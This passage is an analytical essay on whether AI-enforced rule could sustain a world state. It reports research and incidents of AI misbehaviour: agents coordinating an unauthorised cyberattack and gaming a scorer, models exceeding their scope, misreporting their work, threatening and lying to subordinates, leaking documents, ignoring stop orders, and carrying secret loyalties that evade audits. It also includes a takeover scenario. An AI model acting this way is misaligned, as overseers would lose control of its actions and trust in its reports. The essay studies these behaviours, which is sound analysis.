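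Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for shaping a model rather than a binding commitment by Anthropic. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly objects that a real constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which this one does not set out to do. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, but he thinks that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

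The refusal rates therefore describe how models treat ordinary customers, but a world ruler would soon control how the models are trained. Until then, refusals might seriously hinder him, because he would depend on companies he doesn't control. Afterward, they would mostly reflect what he wants.

The ruler may even want more refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model would not help a subject get round a curfew, and the ruler would not need to train it specially to refuse. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as freer ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information also carries over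 into what language models refuse to do.

### Agents that go beyond their orders

Even a model that never refuses may not do what its owner intended. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with authoritarian states' propaganda operations abroad. Most helped at least some of the time. Some that complied invented details that made the claims more harmful, while others toned the claims down. A ruler who wanted to frighten a province without starting a panic could object to either.

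Orders usually contain restrictions as well as goals, and a model may drop a restriction that gets in the way of a goal. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models advise on a company's purchases and gave them an environmental rule for large ones. Suppliers that met the rule cost nearly twice as much as the others. Stating the rule was not enough to make the models follow it, and stating a penalty could backfire, because a model might compare the fine with the savings and break the rule. A police model told to meet an arrest quota but spare the ruler's supporters might likewise arrest supporters to meet the quota.

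In a much more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents had coordinated it over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board.

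The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Greenblatt (2026) says they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept the results. They were still pursuing high scores, which was roughly their goal, but by means OpenAI had never approved.

For a ruler, the cooperation might be more alarming than the break-in. Dictators often try to prevent coups by keeping their commanders from talking to each other, but these agents cooperated even though OpenAI had put them in separate environments. One agent did call the attack malicious and decide not to take part, according to an extract in LessWrong's discussion of the report. A commenter there criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators too tightly, so they may have missed things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent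 root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

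The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, that model completed an unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that more capable models are more obedient.

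This may be because GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to stop before it finished a task, a change reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A police machine would have to get past obstacles such as locked doors to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may exceed its permitted scope, for example by breaking into the house of the ruler's ally.

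A ruler would also need to call his machines off. *SysAdmin* (2026) ordered models to abandon a task because of a security alert. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it doubted that the order was genuine, even though the order carried the correct code. In one refusal, a model reasoned that an adversary had stolen the code. This suspicion is sensible, since a machine that obeys anyone with the right code will obey a thief, but it may also lead a machine to keep firing after the ruler has told it to stop.

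Having AI systems supervise other AI systems might help, but the ruler would then depend on the supervisors' reports. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which a manager model had a subordinate that refused a task. Anthropic's models made no threats and did not lie about the result. All the other developers' models threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also falsely claimed that it had completed the task, much as a district chief might tell his superiors that his unhappy district is content.

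### Machines that serve someone else

AI systems may disobey a new commander because they are still following an old one. Lawfare describes an experiment in which a model had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, at a company that later changed direction. An apparent competitor then asked for confidential plans. All 16 models tested were willing to leak documents, even though the researchers had made clear that they would not punish or replace a model that refused.

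This is a problem for a ruler who hopes machines will preserve his goals after his death. His heir might want to relax a rule or make peace with a province, and machines that still served the ruler's goals could treat the heir as an obstacle. The heir could at least read the ruler's instructions and foresee the conflict.

A secret loyalty gives no such warning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines it as an objective inside a model that favours a particular actor and takes effect only under a private condition. The researchers trained such loyalties into models, then had auditors examine the models from outside. Even when the auditors knew whom a model was supposed to favour, they had trouble telling loyal models from ordinary ones. Each trained model showed loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of 20 conversations, but one small model without this training showed something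 similar in 70% of its conversations.

The experiment shows that people can build a secret loyalty into a model, though not that anyone has done so in a model the public uses. A ruler would be better placed than these auditors to find one, since he could have experts examine the model's internal workings and training records. But the experts most able to find a planted loyalty are often also the most able to plant one, so the ruler would face the same guardianship problem with his inspectors.

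### Copies that fail together

All this evidence may be of faults that engineers have not fixed yet. Developers already have a lot of control over what their models refuse, as the range from 0% to 91.3% on Hall's test suggests. OpenAI also found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before releasing it. And a ruler needs only machines that obey better than the people he could recruit, since governments survive even though human police take bribes, desert and ignore orders.

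The other reading is that using machines replaces many small failures with a few enormous ones. Suppose a ruler has ten million machines, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 100,000 fail each year whether they fail separately or together, but the risk of disaster is greater if they fail together.

| Ten million machines | Chance that at least two million fail in the same year | Chance that all fail in the same year |
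|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently | Practically none | Practically none |
| All share one model and one flaw | 1% | 1% |
| Five equal groups, each with a separately built model | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

Human soldiers fall between the first two rows because they share grievances and watch what their comrades do. With five separate models, the ruler almost never loses everything, but about once in 20 years he faces two million or more hostile machines.

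The tests suggest that both the second and third rows are too simple, because copies of a model do not always act alike. Grok 4 destroyed the evidence in half its runs, GPT-5.2 ignored the order to stop in about 40%, and at least one of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. A flaw might therefore disable part of the force rather than all of it. But the same variation weakens the argument that identical machines will never split into factions, since some copies could turn on the ruler while others did not.

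Separately built models may have more in common than the third row implies. In Martorell and colleagues' test, all 24 models refused power grabs most often and harmless requests for power least often. American and Chinese models were also both biased towards helping others take power from the United States. Developers learn from each other and train on much of the same text, so two models from rival companies could easily have the same blind spot.

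Engineers can probably make machines reliable enough for routine enforcement, because frequent failures show up in testing and can then be corrected. Rare failures are much harder to find. Nobody can convincingly rehearse a worldwide uprising or the ruler's death, particularly with models that behave differently when they suspect a test. When General Xu refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government could replace him and send other units. If every unit ran the same model, they might all refuse at once, leaving the government with no replacements.

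A ruler who depends entirely on force might not survive a day without his police, while a government that most people accept could survive a few days. The ruler could keep a human army in reserve, but he would have to keep it loyal through all the years he didn't need it.

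## Surveys and experiments on whether people would consent, submit or resist

A world ruler could survive more failures of his AI enforcement if most people accepted his rule. Morgenthau thought most people would not accept it. Speer cited polls against this view, but they covered only Western countries. Later surveys have covered a much larger share of the world's population.

### Support for a world government

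For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries with 54% of the world's population. Nearly all the answers date from 2018 to 2021. They randomly assigned respondents to read different descriptions of a world government. One description gave no details. Others said that the government would be democratic, that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" while national governments kept control of everything else, or both.

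| Description of the world government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues such as climate change and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Most people therefore seem open to a world government with limited powers and leaders they could vote for. This counts against Morgenthau's answer to the first of Mill's questions, whether people would accept the government. Support was generally higher in countries that were populous, poor, weak or unfree, perhaps because their people expected to gain from the change. The United States was the only country where a majority rejected every version, with 55% opposing even a democratic government limited to global issues. American opposition matters more than the country's share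 of the world's population suggests, because a world state that nations joined voluntarily would need American forces.

Much of the support was weak. Weighted by population, 19% strongly supported the democratic world government limited to global issues, while 28% somewhat supported it. The scale had no neutral option, so respondents had to either support or oppose it. In China, 71% were in favour, but only 6% strongly.

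Support also depended heavily on how the government was described. Telling people that it would be democratic raised support by 13 points when countries were weighted by population, and by 19 points when they were weighted equally. A ruler could make the same claim without ever holding a fair election. People may not judge distant institutions very strictly. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in 17 countries did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic, although many scholars do. But the claim would probably lose its effect once the conduct of the ruler's police contradicted it.

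Neither Speer's polls nor Ghassim and Pauli's survey asked respondents to give anything up. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) reports a harder test. Fabre and colleagues asked people in the United States and four Western European countries about a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. To check whether people exaggerated their support to look good, they used a list experiment, in which respondents say how many items on a list they support but not which ones, so nobody has to reveal an embarrassing opinion. They found no sign of exaggeration. Given a choice of political programmes, six in ten respondents preferred one that included the scheme.

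People may well be sincere when they say they would pay for a global policy they like. But a government also needs obedience from people who voted against its policies, and none of these surveys measures whether they would obey. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi thinks a democratic world state is possible. Yet in Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he acknowledges that supporting a world government in a survey is different from campaigning for it or voting for parties that want it. He adds that many people might hesitate once they had considered what it involved.

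Koenig-Archibugi also tested whether the world is too divided for a single democracy. He trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a country's democracy would survive, based on its religions, languages, inequality and other features, and then applied it to an imaginary state containing all of humanity. This state's predicted chance of remaining democratic was about the same as that of an average country that has been a democracy at some point since 1900. If that is right, diversity alone would not make a world state fail. But every country in his data had other countries around it, unlike a world state. His imaginary state also starts as a democracy, so we can learn little from the estimate about a state that most of its people never agreed to join.

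### Loyalty to people everywhere

The realists thought of community as something people feel towards each other, which is different from supporting an institution. In the Pew Research Center's *Connectedness to community, country and the world*, Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues (2023) asked people in 24 countries how close they felt to various groups. In the median country, 83% felt close to people in their own country and 50% to people all over the world.

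Only 22% of Indonesians told Pew that they felt close to people all over the world, but about 80% of those in Ghassim and Pauli's survey supported a democratic world government for global issues. The two surveys sampled different people in different years, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Indonesians may want a world government for what it would do for them. That could be enough to set one up, but people who support a government for its benefits have less reason to keep supporting it when it decides against them.

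A person can be loyal to both a country and the world, as many Americans are to both their state and the Union. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 39% felt close to their local community, their country and people everywhere. A world state would need to know which loyalty wins when they conflict, and survey results on this vary widely with how the question is asked. The Christian Science Monitor's *Less nationalism?* compares two questions from a 2016 poll. Most respondents agreed that they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. But when asked to choose their most important identity from five options, 52% chose their country and 17% chose the world, according to GlobeScan. Another 9% chose their religion and 8% their race or culture.

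People's answers also change quickly. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of more than 22,000 people in 31 countries, in which four in ten said they felt more like citizens of the world than of their own country. Respondents also said whether they wanted their taxes to go towards global problems, and whether international institutions should be able to enforce solutions on issues like the environment. Agreement with all three statements rose in 24 of the countries. A year earlier, the trend was downward, according to Global Nation's *We The Peoples Slides Deck* (2026). The statement about enforcement, which had majority support, comes closest to the question of a world state. But respondents could agree with it while imagining that the rules would be enforced against somebody else.

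Some evidence suggests that younger people identify with the world more than older people do. UNICEF's *Global citizens*, based on a survey with Gallup in 55 countries, reports that 27% of people aged 15 to 24 felt most connected with the world, compared with 14% of those aged 65 or over. A world community might slowly form if the young kept this feeling as they aged. However, Global Nation's slides show that in 2024 fewer members of Generation Z than millennials, the generation before them, called themselves world citizens. Even if the trend is real, it would take decades to produce the loyalty Morgenthau had in mind.

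### Being watched by a machine

A ruler who could not rely on loyalty would have to watch people, and they might react differently to being watched by machines than by other people. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared the two kinds of surveillance in four experiments. In the first, 107 people in the United States recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy at 2.8 under AI and 3.3 under a person. They also wanted to resist the AI more than the person, for example by trying to game the system.

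In the next two experiments, groups of university students invented theme parks on a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, the watcher told the students in each group that they were not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for their park and could comment on the study afterwards.

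| Experiment | Result | Watched by "AI" | Watched by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 157 students | Criticised the surveillance | 31% | 7% |
| | Ideas per student | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Second, 117 students | Criticised the surveillance | 12% | 0% |
| | Ideas per student | 6.2 | 7.7 |

In the first of these experiments, the research assistant spoke to the students, while the supposed AI sent them a written message. In the second, both sent written messages. The differences shrank but did not disappear, although the 12% who criticised the AI were only seven students.

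In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. When the purpose was only to give them helpful feedback, the algorithm was no worse than the person. The purpose mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did the monitoring. Among people monitored by the algorithm, the intention to quit was 5.2 out of 7 when it evaluated them and 4.3 when it only gave feedback.

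By contrast, Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, reported five experiments in which people accepted tracking at work more readily when only technology did it, because they worried less about someone judging them. The two sets of results are compatible if people like a machine that informs them and dislike one that can reward or punish them, as a world ruler's surveillance clearly could.

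But the human watcher in Schlund and Zitek's laboratory was a harmless research assistant. For people in a conquered country, the alternative to a machine might be a foreign policeman who despises them or wants a bribe. Some of them might prefer the machine, at least until it made a mistake and nobody would listen to them.

People seem to fear such mistakes in particular. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect a human to understand their intentions better than an algorithm would. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) similarly argues, from a survey of European online workers, that workers' responses to surveillance depend partly on whether the system takes their actions out of context.

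This fear can stop people from doing things that break no rule. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who tried to sit like a mannequin during exams, in case the monitoring software misread her movements. Someone who thinks a machine might mistake a joke for sedition has the same reason to stop joking, and might also avoid lawful political talk, which is even easier to misread. Such caution would make it harder for a ruler's opponents to find each other, but would also add to preference falsification.

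The ruler might lose good work as well as information. Students supposedly monitored by AI produced 20% to 27% fewer ideas, even though the subject was theme parks. The loss of autonomy did not explain the drop, although Schlund and Zitek had expected students to hold back ideas as a form of resistance. The students may have found it hard to concentrate. If surveillance has the same effect on engineers, a ruler who watches them closely for treason will get worse work from them.

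We can learn much less from these experiments about whether people under coercion would submit. The student volunteers could leave, and could complain without being punished. People in a police state could be imprisoned for complaining, so they might resent the surveillance more than the students did but show it less. The experiments were also short, and all the students came from a rich Western country. Over years, people might get used to being watched by machines, as Chen and Zhan found Chinese citizens do, or their anger might build until an event like the Ürümqi fire led them to protest.

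### Persuasion by AI

A ruler might do better to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

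The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average movement towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
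| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

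In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

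A ruler could have the AI repeat the conversation. If the AI's effect shrank at a steady rate over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months, so monthly conversations might keep opinion well above where it started. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which the experiments did not test. People might grow bored, or the AI might run out of new arguments.

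Persuasion would be easier in some ways for the ruler of a world state, because he could control every persuasive AI and allow none to argue against him. In other ways it would be harder than it was in the experiments. People can discuss a British policy with a stranger with little at stake, but a conquered people would know that the AI worked for the government that had conquered them. They could end the conversation fastest by pretending to agree, and the ruler would again face preference falsification. Their friends and relatives might also quietly contradict the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

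### Changed opinions and loyalty

Even effective persuasion would not solve the guardianship problem. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That is an impressive result for an election campaign, but a ruler needs near unanimity among his engineers. If he had a thousand disloyal engineers and won over 48% of them, 520 would remain, and one might be enough to betray him. The engineers also know how the persuasion works, which might make them harder to convince.

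Loyalty also requires much more of a person than an opinion or a donation. The participants who gave 21 pence more to charity did so from a bonus they had just received, after about ten minutes of persuasion. A loyal citizen pays taxes every year and accepts decisions that hurt their own region, usually when nobody is trying to persuade them. None of the experiments tested anything like this. A ruler who controlled schools as well as chatbots could try to influence children for years, and we know very little about what effect AI could have over that time.

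If the ruler succeeded, and most people came to feel real loyalty to the world state and to think it just, a world community would exist. The feasibility claim would still be true, since it concerns only world states without one. But the realists' belief that statesmen and peoples have to build the community slowly before a world state can last would be wrong. Morgenthau allowed for something like this when he wrote that a conqueror could mould his subjects' minds.

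A community that a ruler produced in this way could still differ from one that people formed freely. People agree freely when they can hear the other side, refuse the conversation and change their minds without punishment. Such agreement has already survived some criticism, so a government can usually tolerate more. Agreement based on one-sided or false claims could weaken as soon as someone answered them, so the ruler would have to keep punishing critics even after nearly everyone supported him.

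## Scenarios and forecasts for how one power could gain the monopoly

Being able to police the world with machines would not be enough to conquer it. China has probably automated more of its policing than any other country, but its cameras give it no power over the United States, Russia or the six other states with nuclear weapons. To create a world state, someone has to overpower these governments, get them to agree to a common authority, or take control away from humans altogether.

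Writers on AI have described how each of these could happen. Most of their scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or on superintelligence, which would be far better. Nobody has seen what either would do to the balance of power, so the evidence is mainly economic models, historical analogies and measurements of today's AI.

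### An economy that outgrows the world

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. A country could gain one by building a better army. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could also gain one through economic growth, without attacking anyone.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Forethought thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on robots and AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years,

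Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k measures how much size speeds up growth. Suppose that the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else forms a single bloc that starts with 40% and grows at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output compared with the start | Everyone else's | Leader's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 69% |
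| 15 | 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 16.6 | 250 times | 3 times | 99% |

The leader's share rises slowly for a decade and then very fast, so rivals might not see the danger until they had little time to respond. By the last row, the leader's economy would double in less than two weeks. Forethought considers doubling within weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

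The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the American share by eight would give more than 100%, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives 73%.) Britain is a weak precedent for gaining a monopoly, though, because it never came close to half of world output and lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany within about a century.

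Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries could catch up by copying, which is partly how Britain's rivals caught up. Copying is much easier than inventing, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. American AI might end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of these services abroad. But its stated policy, described in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), is to seek dominance through technology exports. These exports might make other countries dependent, but would also give them machines to take apart and copy.

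Forethought thinks a government would be most likely to make the effort if a small group had seized power in its country, or if the United States and its allies acted together to shut out authoritarian states. The allies already produce more than half of world output. But an alliance that outgrew everyone else would become a world state only if one member government, or a common body, could give orders to the others.

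A single company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, so its capital would have to double every month. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, although a later note says that faster doubling now seems more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, during which its home government could take it over.

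### Wealth and nuclear weapons

Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a world state needs force as well as wealth. North Korea produces less than a thousandth of world output, yet the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A country with 99% of the world's output might still face several such holdouts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by shutting down their power grids, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that threat too, would be enough for a world state. A country might gain this monopoly by finding all its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

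*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula that shows how much would have to change. Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attempt, and π the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A strike pays only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success makes sense only if winning is worth more than 910. At a 95% chance, winning need only be worth a little over 6. AI that could find submarines might therefore make a previously unthinkable attack look sensible. But a would-be world ruler would have to disarm eight other nuclear powers. Even with an independent 95% chance of success against each, he would have about a one in three chance of failing against at least one.

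Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could get the odds even that high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test this yet, though the scenario may depend on it more than on any other assumption. If Fearon is right, an economically dominant country would be very rich but would still have to bargain with the others.

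### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals could also stop the leader earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable any AI project that threatened to give one country control over the rest, whether or not that country could control its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start with spying. It might then use hackers or insiders to sabotage a model's training and make the damage look like ordinary faults, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Burying a data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

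The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues mention only partly support their argument. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and it never acted on Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. States seem more willing to attack a weak rival's project than a strong one's, and the countries most likely to try for an AI monopoly are the two strongest.

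Timing is another difficulty. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate with the missiles it has left. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that a country that has lost the race to AGI has no comparable way to retaliate, so it has to act before the race ends. It will then know least about whether its rival's project is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government could therefore easily bomb a harmless data centre or wait too long to bomb a dangerous one.

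Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will rely on cyberattacks, which cause less damage and outrage than bombs. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if better defences made AI companies very hard to hack, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

If MAIM works, several powers keep watching and threatening each other, and none of them imposes a world state by force. If it fails, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is.

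### The size of the leader's margin

Morgenthau's conqueror had to keep his superiority in the technology of domination. A rough measure of the current margin is the gap between the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A government with enough computers should be no further behind than the best open-weight model, unless the leader has something better that it has not released. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the gap is also some evidence about the contest between the United States and China.

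In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the gap on its general capability index had averaged four months since January. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps to attack.

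| Measure | How far the best open-weight model trails |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The sources disagree about the trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

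These figures may understate the lead. They count from public release, so a company that secretly used a model for three months would be three months further ahead than they show. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Open-weight models may also do worse at the tasks that matter most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels of a test on exploiting software flaws, although it beat the open-weight model that AISI had ranked highest in July.

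Even eight months is very little time to conquer the world through industrial growth. At Forethought's estimate of one doubling a year, a country could increase its stock of factories and machines by about 26% in four months and 59% in eight. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to build a world empire.

A short lead could matter much more if AI speeds up research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that design their successors without human help and fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal over three years of progress at the ordinary pace. The follower would speed up four months later, so the leader would have to stop it before then. The leader could do this with software alone if its AI could break into the follower's data centres and disable them. It would take longer if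 the leader had to build robots, interceptors or submarine-hunting drones first.

The lead might also grow once AI does the research. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply because no human would know the important secrets. A country could then outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This depends on the AI systems keeping the secrets, and the agents that set up their own message board at OpenAI are a reason to doubt that they would.

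So for one country to gain the monopoly this way, AI would have to speed up growth or research enormously, and the leader would have to keep its discoveries from spreading, survive sabotage and disarm every other nuclear power. Only the size of the lead has been measured carefully. It is four to eight months, which is too short unless the speed-up is very large.

### Governments that agree to share enforcement

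Governments could also create the monopoly by treaty. They would not need a world community for this if each expected to be safer under common enforcement. Niebuhr objected that nations give up power only when they have some reason to, and fear of AI might be one.

Whether it is one depends on how governments see the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when self-interest would lead states to stop developing superintelligence. It cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who regard the race as a trust dilemma and reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas each side in a trust dilemma prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too.

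Suppose a government values both sides holding back at 10, racing while its rival holds back at 8, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will. Inspections could give it that confidence. But if it values racing while its rival holds back at 12, racing is always better, however much it trusts its rival. Whether the value is closer to 8 or 12 depends largely on whether leaders think the winner would stay in control of its AI, since they have much less reason to want to win if they expect the winner to lose control.

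Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think the threat of sabotage could help, since a country that can disable its rival's data centres can demand to inspect them instead.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how such a deal might go further. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an end to an arms race, and the two governments let them design a joint successor to keep both sides to the treaty. Neither government knows that its AI is pursuing its own aims. The successor serves the two AI systems and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the Americans keep control of their AI, the Chinese system betrays its government,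 and countries join a federal world government that the United States dominates in practice.

The scenario illustrates a problem with joint enforcement, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Two governments that distrust each other would need an enforcer that neither could override. If both lost the power to override it, the enforcer would have the monopoly of force, and they would have to be right about its goals the first time. Kokotajlo does not expect a good agreement. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with him, reports that he gives odds of roughly 25% to 30% for a future with international coordination, hardware that verifies compliance, and democratic decisions about the values of superintelligent AI.

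Actual talks are at a much earlier stage. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The passages on AI do not limit what either country may build or give anyone a right to inspect.

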